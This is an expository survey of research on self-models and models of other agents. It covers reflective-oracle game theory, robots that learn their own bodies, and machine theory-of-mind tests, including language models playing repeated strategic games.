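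There can be more than one fixed point. For example, if a program outputs 1 when the oracle answers "yes" and 0 when it answers "no", the probability of "yes" can consistently be 0, one half or 1. Barasz and colleagues objected to fixed points because a program has no way to choose between several of them. With a reflective oracle the choice is still arbitrary, but it is the same for every program that uses the oracle.

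### From the oracle to equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues then built an agent with two actions, 0 and 1. It calculates how good each action would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, by imagining its own action replaced and everything else in the world left as it is. It can't do this by running the world, since the world may contain other agents that would run the world in turn. Instead it writes a small program that outputs 1 with this probability:

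```
(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2
```

This value is greater than one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the value is greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and the other action if it is no.

In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability q, heads is worth q to the matcher and tails is worth 1 − q, so the formula gives q. The matcher therefore asks the oracle whether q is greater than one half. By the same calculation, if the matcher shows heads with probability p, the mismatcher asks whether 1 − p is greater than one half. The oracle's rules are satisfied only if p and q are both one half. Each agent makes a single query, so neither has to simulate the other, and the oracle supplies the coin tosses.

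Agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes them play it. Nobody has to tell them which parts of their world are players. Binmore thought that no machine could both predict its opponents perfectly and play against them. This partly answers his objection, because these agents can know the exact probabilities of each other's moves without knowing which move the other will make. In the prisoner's dilemma, they defect even against an exact copy of themselves, because each evaluates its own action while holding the other's fixed.

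### A prior that includes its own owner

In 2016, Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to work on the grain-of-truth problem, which is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best reply for a player who is unsure which of them a rival is using. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues give a fuller version of the construction in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

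1. List every program that tosses coins and consults one particular reflective oracle. Some of them never finish, so they don't define a strategy. The oracle's answers fill in the missing probabilities, and every program on the list then counts as a strategy.
2. Give each strategy a positive weight and average them. With the oracle's help a program can compute this average, so the average is on the list too.
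3. A player who believes that its rival follows this average needs the best reply to it. A program can estimate the value of each action and ask the oracle which is higher, so the best reply is also on the list.

Each player therefore assigns positive probability to its rival's actual behavior, even though the rival reasons the same way. AIXI fails at step 3 because none of the programs on its list can compute its best action.

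Nachbar's impossibility result doesn't apply because it requires every random strategy in the set to have a definite counterpart that only makes moves the random one would make reasonably often. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy with no such counterpart. In round t, it queries the oracle for the next move of the t-th program on the list and makes a different move. Every definite strategy is on the list, so each one makes at least one move that this strategy would not make reasonably often.

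Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either. It relied on changing payoffs by arbitrary small amounts, which isn't possible here because a program has to compute the payoffs. The oracle also affects the players' beliefs when it fills in the missing probabilities, and it can make heads and tails exactly equal in value, so that players are willing to randomize.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that in a repeated game with known rules, players with these beliefs come to play almost as they would in some approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the players care little about future rounds, they end up showing each side of the coin about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper had not correctly stated or proved this result. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers.

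When the players don't know the rules, a good prior isn't enough, because a player may believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous and so never try anything that could prove it wrong. The 2016 paper therefore used Thompson sampling to make players explore. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again. Over time, the probability that each player is close to its best reply approaches 1, even if none knew at the start that other players existed.

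### Agents that predict their own actions

All these players learn about their environment, including their rivals, but they treat their own strategy as separate from it. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues partly removed this separation with Self-AIXI, which also predicts its own future actions. It chooses the action that looks best, assuming it will then behave as predicted, rather than planning far ahead. Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI, but their argument required Self-AIXI to be on its own list of possible strategies, which they had not shown. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues each used reflective oracles to fill this gap.

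Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues propose agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including both what the agent does and what happens to it. Such an agent treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it is in, which can change what it expects others to do.

Suppose an agent is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that may have come from the same developer. It gives these probabilities to the four possible universes:

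| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent defects | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the agent cooperates, only the top row remains, so the rival cooperates with probability 0.9 and the agent expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points. If it defects, it expects 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 points. It therefore cooperates. With separate beliefs about itself and its rival, it would expect the rival to cooperate half the time whatever it did. It would then expect 1 point from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the agent is more than 75 per cent sure that the two will make the same move.

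FairBot can cooperate in this situation only if it has its rival's code, whereas this agent needs only to believe that the two are alike. Meulemans and colleagues measure the strength of such beliefs by how much information the agent's own strategy carries about the rest of its universe. This is about 0.53 bits in the example, and would be 1 bit if the agent were certain that its rival was a copy.

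A rational agent should arguably expect other agents to be somewhat similar to itself. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse the same code. A prior that favours short programs therefore gives such universes extra weight, and any prior of AIXI's kind provably links an agent's strategy to its environment to some degree. Averaged over its own prior, an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well as one that treats its strategy and environment as independent, but it may learn more slowly in a particular universe where the agents are unlike each other.

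The version of the agent that plans perfectly has a self-model but ignores it when planning, because it works out the best action at every future step and doesn't need to predict its own behavior. A second version looks only a few steps ahead and uses the self-model to estimate everything after that. As the agent acts, the self-model learns to predict its improved choices. If the agent looks k steps ahead and then relies on a self-model that has learned to plan k steps ahead, it is in effect planning 2k steps ahead, and the horizon keeps growing.

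### What the result depends on

Meulemans and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that such agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are linked to its rivals' actions, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs.

The agent's prior must contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent. This condition is harder to meet than it is for AIXI, because the agent's actions depend on its prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe that the prior has to include. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) introduces Joint AIXI, an agent that uses AIXI's kind of prior to predict its own actions and its percepts as a single sequence. According to Meulemans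 and colleagues, Joint AIXI's own behaviour falls outside its hypotheses, and it never learns to predict some sequences of actions and percepts. Adding self-prediction to AIXI is therefore not enough to meet the condition. Meulemans and colleagues meet it by extending reflective oracles, and also with their own universal predictor, which the programs it predicts can consult.

The agent must also give some probability to every possible history, including those in which it takes an action it has ruled out. Otherwise it could not work out what to expect from that action. One easy way to do this is to include a universe in which everything happens at random.

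The most debatable assumption is that these agents follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents instead follow causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes. A causal theorist would object that the agent's move does not affect its rival's, so defecting gains a point whatever the rival does. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential decision theory because it allows new kinds of cooperation and suits current AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another, but neither reason answers this objection.

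The equilibrium is also subjective, so some of the beliefs that support it may be false. Suppose an agent always cooperates because it thinks that if it defected, its rival would too. The rival may in fact cooperate regardless, but the agent never defects, so it never finds out. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to show that the agents' behaviour is also optimal given how similar they really are.

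### From existence proofs to algorithms

None of this work provides an algorithm that someone could use to play against a real rival. The best computability result is that some reflective oracles, and the strategies built on them, are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer but can't tell how close it is. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever halts by answering "no" until it sees it halt and "yes" from then on. The guesses are eventually right, but nobody can safely act on a "no" because it might still change. Wyeth and colleagues say that a computer can approximate their solution as closely as desired, but this is true only if there is no limit on how long the computer can run.

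Fallenstein and colleagues give a method for answering a limited set of queries. The programs in these queries may consult the oracle at most B times each, and only on queries in the same set. For n queries, the researchers construct a game with n × (2B + 1) players whose equilibria provide correct answers. With ten queries and B = 3, the game has 70 players. Standard algorithms can find equilibria, but none is known to be fast for all large games.

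The players must also share one oracle. If their reflective oracles differed, they could fill in missing probabilities or break ties differently, and the proofs would no longer apply. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify this assumption for people in general. They think it is more reasonable for an agent predicting itself, and speculate that it might hold for members of the same culture or parts of a single mind.

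Meulemans and colleagues see language-model agents as a practical counterpart to their theoretical ones, because language models predict actions and observations in a single stream. But the theorems apply only to a predictor that assigns nonzero probability to the true universe, including its own behaviour, and training a network on text does not guarantee that.

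## Robots that learn models of their own bodies, 2006 to 2026

A robot arm needs a much smaller self-model than these theoretical agents do. To pick up a cup, it has to predict where its hand will be when its joints turn to given angles. Engineers normally build this model from drawings of the robot's parts and equations for how its joints move. If a link bends or a motor fails, the model becomes wrong, and most robots have no way to correct it.

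Since 2006, several research groups have built robots that learn models of their own bodies. The robot moves, records data from its sensors or a camera, and adjusts a predictive model until it fits the data. The designers choose only the model's general form, such as a simulation or a neural network, and the robot learns the details from its own movements. McCarthy, by contrast, wanted designers to give a program a language in which it could state facts about itself.

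### A four-legged robot that tests its own models

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University described a four-legged, eight-motor robot that worked out its own shape. It started with no information about how its parts fitted together. Each candidate model was a simulation of eight limb parts joined in some arrangement, and a good model had to reproduce how the real robot's body tilted when it moved.

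1. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. It searched for 15 models that would have tilted in roughly the same way.
3. It searched for a new movement on which those models disagreed most about the resulting tilt.
4. It made that movement, added the result to its records and returned to step 2.
5. After 16 rounds, it took the most accurate model and searched in simulation for a way to walk forward.

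Step 3 makes each movement more informative. Suppose half the models have a long left leg and the other half a short one. If they all predict the same tilt when the right leg moves, moving that leg won't help the robot choose between them, but moving the left leg could rule out half.

The researchers compared this method with two others that used random movements. They ran each method 30 times on the intact robot and 30 times after removing the lower part of one leg. Each run used 16 physical movements and roughly 250,000 to 300,000 simulations.

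| How the robot chose its movements | Runs that found the right arrangement | Average error, intact robot | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with all modelling at the end | 7 of 30 | 9.62 cm | 5.60 cm |
| At random, with modelling after each movement | 8 of 30 | 9.70 cm | 4.55 cm |
| By disagreement between models | 13 of 30 | 7.31 cm | 2.17 cm |

Choosing movements by disagreement helped, but it still found the wrong arrangement in 17 of 30 runs. The robot had no drawing of itself to check its models against. Models that disagreed more tended to be less accurate, though the correlation was only 0.425, so the researchers chose the run whose models agreed most and used its best model to plan 30 ways of walking. The real robot generally moved forward when it tried them, though not always as far as the model predicted. It made no such progress with 30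 random patterns of movement.

After the damage, the robot started from this model and re-estimated the lengths of its limbs. It then planned a new way of walking and could move forward again. This task was easier than the first because the researchers kept the arrangement of limbs fixed, so the robot only had to detect that one leg was shorter.

Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of trial movements to recover from damage. A planetary rover could not safely make that many, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

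A robot can also recover from damage without a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes a second family of methods, in which the robot searches directly for a way of moving that works. These methods often assume that the damaged robot still resembles a simulation of the intact one. Self-modelling can cope with larger changes but needs a lot of data. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) lists two four-legged robots that learned to walk by direct trial, one in 80 minutes and the other in three hours. Recovery alone therefore doesn't show that a robot has a self-model. We know the 2006 robot has one because its designers wrote the planning program that uses the model.

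### Neural networks as body models

A person can identify each part of the robot's body in the 2006 robot's simulations. Later researchers mostly used neural networks, which are harder to inspect but can represent more complicated shapes.

In 2019 Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson, of Columbia University, trained a network to model an arm with four joints. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts 2019), the university's announcement of the work, reports that the arm first made about 1,000 random movements. After less than 35 hours of training, the network's predictions matched the real arm to within about 4 cm. The arm then used the network to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44 per cent of the time when it relied on the model alone. When the researchers replaced one part with a deformed one,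 the robot detected the change, retrained its model and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

This network predicted only the gripper's position, but an arm may also have to keep its elbow clear of a wall. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore trained a network on the whole shape of an arm. Given a set of joint angles and any point in space, the network estimates how far the point is from the arm's surface. A planning program can then check whether the arm would touch any point on an obstacle during a movement.

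The researchers recorded the real arm in 7,888 poses with five depth cameras, and the resulting model was accurate to about 1 per cent of the arm's workspace. They tested planning in simulation, with 100 targets and a block in the way. The program found 95 paths that it predicted would be safe, and 92 of them were.

The model could also help diagnose damage. In one test the researchers unplugged a motor, which left a joint stuck at 90 degrees, and in another they attached a plastic stick to the gripper. In both cases the arm's shape no longer matched the model's prediction. The program then searched for the joint angles that best explained the shape in the camera images.

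- With the unplugged motor, the angle it inferred for that joint stayed near 90 degrees whatever the command, so it concluded that the motor was broken.
- With the stick, the inferred angles all matched the commands, so it concluded that the arm had changed shape.

The network adapted to the new body after training on 50 new examples, which took about eight minutes. The researchers had programmed in these two possibilities and did not test both at once, which made the diagnosis easier.

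Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023; journal version 2025), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. Their network predicts which points in space the arm fills and which of those the camera can see. A program turns the predictions into a silhouette, compares it with the arm's silhouette in the video and corrects the network. The researchers collected 12,000 images and kept 2,000 for testing. Using the model, a four-jointed arm followed a spiral path and moved around obstacles. When the researchers fitted a bent link, the predictions no longer matched the video, but the errors fell as the network trained on new images.

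Hu and colleagues measured the model's error only by comparing images, because they had no direct measurement of the arm's three-dimensional shape. They also built the rotation of the first two joints into the model, so the network did not have to learn the arm's entire structure.

Engineers can also easily model four-jointed arms by hand. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared self-modelling with learning a behaviour directly in *On the origins of self-modeling*, and found that the advantage of self-modelling grew with the number of independent ways a robot could move. This number accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the advantage. If that holds more widely, self-modelling should be most useful for robots with many joints, such as humanoids.

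### Results from 2025 and 2026

Learning from video works less well outside the laboratory. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) ran Hu and colleagues' program on blurred and noisy images, and its predictions became much worse. Against a cluttered background, it could not separate the arm from its surroundings. Rezvani and colleagues restored most of the accuracy by filtering the noise and adding a network that picks out the robot. In the same year, MIT researchers published a system that learns from vision alone how a robot's body responds to commands. In *Robot, know thyself*, MIT EECS describes the system as giving robots "a kind of bodily self-awareness".

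Even with clean images, a model can reproduce a robot's appearance and still be wrong about how it moves. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, compared two models of a simulated seven-jointed arm that differed only in the lines around which the joints turned. Their images were almost equally accurate, but one model misplaced the hand by an average of 34.19 mm and the other by 2.49 mm. When the background was black instead of white, the model with the larger hand error got the better image score. The image errors that Hu and colleagues reported are therefore weak evidence of how accurately their arm could reach.

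Chen and Tan found the joint axes by moving one joint at a time and measuring the hand's position independently of the images. On a real six-jointed arm, their model's predictions of that position were off by a median of 6.4 mm, while the standard engineering model, even after calibration, was off by 11.7 mm. But when the arm reached without feedback for the 12 targets that both models could handle, the learned model had the larger median error, 6.0 mm compared with 4.8 mm. The researchers also had to specify which joints were connected, whereas the 2006 robot had to work this out.

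A robot must also work out which body is its own when the camera can see more than one. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that earlier work assumed the robot already knew this. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, removed this assumption for a humanoid with 29 joints. Their program receives the robot's joint angles, the direction the robot is facing and the outlines of two bodies, without being told which outline is the robot's.

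The program learns to match the robot's joint angles with images from the same moment. The angles should fit one of the two outlines in that moment's image, but will rarely fit an outline from another time, so the program also learns which outline moves with the joints. It chose the correct outline in 99.69 per cent of test images with a person beside the robot, and in 99.50 per cent of simulated images with a second, identical robot. Guessing would be right half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given the same scenes and joint angles, was right 43 per cent of the time with a person and 62 per cent with another robot.

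The researchers then trained a three-dimensional body model on the outlines that the program had selected. Mistakes in the selection make this model less accurate. When the researchers deliberately swapped the two bodies in 10 per cent of the training images, the model began to include ghostly parts around the other body. When they swapped half, the overlap between the predicted and actual outlines fell from 0.90 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match.

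With the correct model, the robot's hand came within 10 cm of a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts, close enough to switch it on. When the arm had to go through a hole in a board first, it succeeded in 10 of 14. The humanoid was much less accurate than the six-jointed arm, whose errors were in millimetres, but it had more joints and no engineering model. The model it used leaves out gravity and contact, so the researchers had to hold the robot up when it copied a person's whole-body movements.

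A rival could probably defeat this method of self-recognition. If an identical robot faced the same way and copied every movement, both outlines would fit the first robot's joint angles equally well.

### Whether a body model is self-awareness

In a Columbia Engineering article about the 2021 model, Lipson called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", though he added that it was "trivial compared to that of humans".

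The best argument for this description is that the robots learn their models, use them to choose movements and revise them after damage. Chen and Tan's comparison also shows that behaviour depends on the model. Changing only the joint axes in the simulated arm's model raised the average reaching error from 2.28 mm to 7.64 mm. Geiping (2026) argues in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that outside observers can check a sense of body position, because the body has a position whether or not anyone reports it, but cannot check introspective reports in the same way.

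The 2006 robot had something like Minsky's M**, a model of how good its self-model was. Disagreement between its 15 models roughly measured what it had yet to learn about its body, and the robot used this measure to choose its next movement.

The main objection is that these models cover only shape and motion. They address only the first of McCarthy's three parts of self-consciousness, facts about one's body as a physical object. The model by Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues can be used to work out whether the arm's elbow will hit a wall. It can't represent that the robot doesn't know where the wall is, why the robot is reaching past the wall, or that a rival has noticed the robot's broken motor. More training data wouldn't change this, because the network takes only joint angles and a point in space and returns a distance. The robot's goals are in a separate planning program that the researchers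 wrote.

The network is a self-model only because the robot's controller uses it. Nothing in the network marks the arm as the robot's own. Someone could copy the network to a separate computer and use it to make the same predictions about the arm.

In *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, Yang (2026) proposes a broader self-model for software agents, which would include an agent's identity, goals, abilities, limits of knowledge and relationships with others. Yang reports no working system or experiments.

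"Primitive self-awareness" is a fair description if it means only having a working model of one's own body. The humanoid goes slightly further, because it can also tell which of two bodies is its own. Chen, Gao and colleagues see this as a first step towards theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others and use them to predict behaviour. So far, though, their program treats the other body only as an outline to exclude.

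## Learned models of other agents, 2018 to 2026

To predict what another agent will do next, a system has to represent what that agent wants and what it has seen, whereas the humanoid robot only had to work out which of two bodies was its own. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network to make such predictions by watching other programs act.

### A network that watches other agents

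Their network, ToMnet, observes agents that move around an 11-by-11 grid containing walls and four objects. Each agent has a favourite object, and an episode ends when it takes one. ToMnet sees the whole grid and every move, but not the agent's rewards or code. It has three parts, which the researchers trained together:

- The *character net* turns each of the agent's earlier episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total summarizes what stays the same about the agent, such as its favourite object.
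- The *mental state net* combines this summary with the agent's moves so far in the current episode. Its output summarizes what may be changing, such as what the agent has seen.
- The *prediction net* takes both summaries and the current grid. It estimates the agent's next move, which object it will take and which squares it will visit.

ToMnet learns a general model from many agents, then adapts it to each new agent it observes. In one experiment, after an agent took a detour to reach an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the orange object from anywhere in a new grid. When an agent took the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain, because some agents in that experiment were penalized heavily for each step and usually took whatever was closest.

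In another experiment the agents were neural networks too. Some couldn't see the grid, some saw a small window around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred each agent's type from its past behaviour. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that followed walls in opposite directions, a difference the researchers hadn't known about.

### A false-belief test on a grid

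Psychologists often test children's theory of mind with a story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say Sally will look for the marble in the basket.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this test for ToMnet.

1. An agent sees its favourite object, but has to visit a starred square before going back for it. It can see only two squares in each direction.
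2. When the agent reaches the star, the objects sometimes swap places.
3. If the favourite object was within two squares, the agent sees that it has gone and is much less likely to turn back. If it was further away, the agent heads for the old location.
4. ToMnet sees the swap in both cases and has to predict the agent's next move.

ToMnet correctly predicted that a nearby swap would change an agent's move and that a distant one would not. It didn't learn exactly how far the agents could see, and overestimated the effect of some swaps outside their view.

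The results were similar when ToMnet had never seen a swap during training, so it can't simply have memorized how agents react to swaps. It may still have learned only that changes far from an agent rarely affect the agent's next move, which would be enough to pass the test.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and ToMnet learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements. But training ToMnet to do this required the agents' real reports, which a rival is unlikely to provide. ToMnet also only observed the agents and took no actions itself, so it never had to use its predictions.

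### Cicero

Cicero, a program that Meta presented in 2022, used predictions of other players' actions to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. According to *SOM* (2026), a paper on opponent modelling, Cicero used a language model to represent the players' beliefs and intentions and to make these predictions.

Cicero predicted each player's likely moves from the board and the messages they had exchanged. A planning program then searched for a good move given these predictions, and a language model wrote messages that fitted the plan. In 40 online games against people, Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game.

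Cicero's designers gave it a planning program that uses its predictions to choose its moves. A general-purpose language model has no such program, so it may predict a rival's behavior correctly and then fail to use the prediction.

### Language models and false-belief stories

Early tests of language models consisted of questions about characters in stories. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. To solve a task, the model had to answer correctly for eight versions of a story, including some in which the character's belief was true.

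In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that an earlier model, GPT-3.5, failed when he made small changes to such stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The model correctly answered that she believes it contains chocolate, but gave the same answer when Ullman made the bag transparent and when he added that Sam could not read.

James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests in 2024. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at recognizing a faux pas, a remark that offends someone by accident. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, notes that the faux pas test was the only one on which Llama 2 outperformed people. The right answer was always that the speaker didn't know the remark would offend, so Llama 2 probably succeeded because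 it tended to answer that speakers didn't know things, even when the story suggested otherwise.

There is also evidence that models use more than surface patterns. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that a model's internal activity indicated whether a character's belief was true, and that changing this activity changed the model's answers.

Results from more recent models have not settled the dispute. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that models often match or beat people on the standard stories. But in the same research, models failed after simple modifications and struggled with tasks that require complex reasoning and planning.

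### Correct predictions that models ignore

*Position* (2024) argues that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken. It distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. A model can answer every question about a story correctly and still be unable to adapt to another player.

The paper grew out of an experiment in which open-source language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always played rock. After a few rounds the models could predict that the opponent would play rock again. They still chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often, so they won about as often as they lost, although paper would have won every round.

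Models can have the same problem with partners. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers, so a fair solution is to take turns. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 could state this solution when asked but didn't follow it in play. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) adds that prompting a model to predict its partner's move can improve coordination.

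A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of how it chose a move, because a model that writes about its opponent may still choose on other grounds. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) collected explanations for nearly 32,000 moves in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the vast majority discussed the opponent in some way. However, the two language models that classified a sample of 3,195 explanations used different standards for what counted as modelling an opponent.

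*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's action fits its stated belief. If the model names one move it expects from its opponent, its action must be a best reply to that move. If it describes several moves as more or less likely, the test converts those words into weights and checks whether the action has the highest expected payoff. In matching pennies, a model playing the matcher that writes "probably heads" passes only if it shows heads. It can pass even if its belief about the opponent is wrong.

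### What models know about a rival before they move

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares language models' stated estimates of how their opponents will play with estimates drawn from the models' internal activity. Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss played repeated two-action games against opponents that chose at random with fixed odds. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate these odds from a language model's internal activity just before it moved. The probe's estimates were more accurate than those the language models stated.

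In about 95 per cent of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 closed only 34.4 per cent of the gap between random play and the best possible play. The models also made poor use of their stated beliefs.

The probe shows that the information was present, not that the models had reached a conclusion and ignored it. The opponent's odds of choosing each action are close to the share of past moves in which it chose that action, and a similar statistical model given only the list of past moves did almost as well. The researchers therefore altered the models' internal activity to represent different odds. In the repeated games, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent by chance, so this information had some influence on their play.

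*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found a closer connection between beliefs and actions. In most of its games, a model was more likely to choose the best action when it had correctly identified its opponent's strategy. Against tit for tat, the model misidentified its opponent in almost half the rounds, but when it was right, it learned to cooperate in return.

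A model can choose the best action without correctly identifying its opponent's strategy. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model identified the strategy only 26 per cent of the time but chose the best action 87 per cent of the time. The best action was to defect, which the model already tended to choose under uncertainty.

### Language models and people against the same rivals

Sohail and colleagues tested people and language models in two games. In the inspection game, an employee works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. The participants played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that learned from their choices and took their reactions into account. The researchers told some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

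| Player | Average points per round | Average when told to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The instruction to predict improved all three models' scores, but GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini worse. Sohail and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reasoning about the employer, but much of it may have come from less rigid play. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in more than 95 per cent of rounds, which an employer that learns can easily exploit. Groups that changed their choices more often also tended to score higher.

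The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three programs. One program did not reason about its opponent's reasoning, and the others did so one or two levels deep. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three and was the only player that did better as the programs became more sophisticated. Its choices fit the pattern of a player reasoning one level deeper than its current opponent, which is the right adjustment. People's choices clearly fit that pattern only against the simplest program.

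This is good evidence that a language model can adapt to a rival, but the comparison with people was uneven. People had three seconds for each choice, while GPT-5 could reason for longer and had the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. The researchers also inferred GPT-5's beliefs from its choices rather than asking it for predictions, so these beliefs, like those in McCarthy's table, are part of an observer's description of the player. Players whose choices more often fitted the right depth did not reliably score higher.

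### Rivals whose beliefs the researchers know

Xie and colleagues could check a model's beliefs about its rival directly. Their game was a repeated version of hide-and-seek with the same payoffs as matching pennies. Some of the rivals were programs that calculated what the model would probably do next, so the researchers knew exactly what these rivals believed. They tested GPT-5.4 on recorded games in three ways:

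- With the rival's exact rules, GPT-5.4 calculated the probability of its next move to within 0.001 in 96.3 per cent of cases.
- Without the rules, it had to work out from past moves what the rival believed. Its estimates were less accurate than always answering 50 per cent.
- With the rival's true belief in place of its own estimate, it chose the best action in 96.3 per cent of cases, up from 66.7 per cent.

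GPT-5.4 was therefore much better at using correct information about its rival than at finding it. But the last test made the task much easier, because a seeker that knows where the hider expects it to look can look in the other place. The test also covered only 54 decisions from six matches.

Sobotka and colleagues found the opposite weakness in open-weight models, which had useful information about their rivals but didn't act on it. The rivals in that study chose their moves with fixed probabilities, so their behaviour was much easier to infer.

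Training can improve a model's play without improving its predictions. Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the best actions in earlier games. Its average score over 50 rounds rose from −13.5 to +2.3 when it played as a seeker against a rival that modelled its learning. Another version, trained to write out its predictions as well, also played better, but its estimates of the rival's next move were less accurate than a constant guess of 50 per cent.

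In a separate training run, the model's choices were consistent with its stated predictions more than 99 per cent of the time, but those predictions were less accurate than making the same guess every time. An AI system can therefore act consistently on an inaccurate model of its rival.

### A formal definition that starts from the self

Cuzzolin proposed a formal definition of machine theory of mind in 2026. In simplified notation, it has two parts:

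```
f: a class of agents → a model m of those agents
m: a description of the environment → insights about the agent
```

The process f learns a model, m, of a class of agents, possibly just one agent, and revises it with experience. The model then produces "insights", such as what the agent will do next, what it intends or how it feels. For a penny-matching program, f would turn a rival's past games into a model of that rival, and m would use the current match to predict the rival's next choice.

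ToMnet roughly fits this pattern: the character net corresponds to f and the other two nets to m. Cuzzolin also sets out eight principles for such a system. It should keep learning, both by observing other agents and by interacting with them. It should also look for evidence to resolve doubts, handle beliefs about beliefs, and allow for uncertainty. But ToMnet's general model is fixed after training, and it never interacts with the agents it observes.

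Cuzzolin argues for another principle, that a system with no evidence about an agent should begin by simulating that agent with its own thinking process, as children seem to do. The system predicts what it would do in the agent's place, with the agent's beliefs and goals, and revises the prediction as evidence comes in. The rock-paper-scissors program Iocaine Powder did something similar when it accounted for the possibility that its rival was using the same predictor.

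A system can use itself as the starting point for simulating another agent only if the two are similar enough, a condition that Cuzzolin accepts. The system must also leave out any information that it has and the other agent lacks. If ToMnet had based its predictions on what it would do with its own view of the grid, it would have predicted that the agent would go to the object's new location, and it would have failed the false-belief test. Cuzzolin suggests that language models' ability to reflect on themselves could provide the starting simulation, but leaves this to future research.

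### Whether good predictions are enough

Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that we understand other people through models much simpler than a description of their neurons, and that a model's value depends on how well it helps us predict and plan. On this view, a system that predicts unfamiliar agents and acts well on its predictions has a theory of mind, whatever mechanism it uses. GPT-5's play against rivals of different depths is a strong example.

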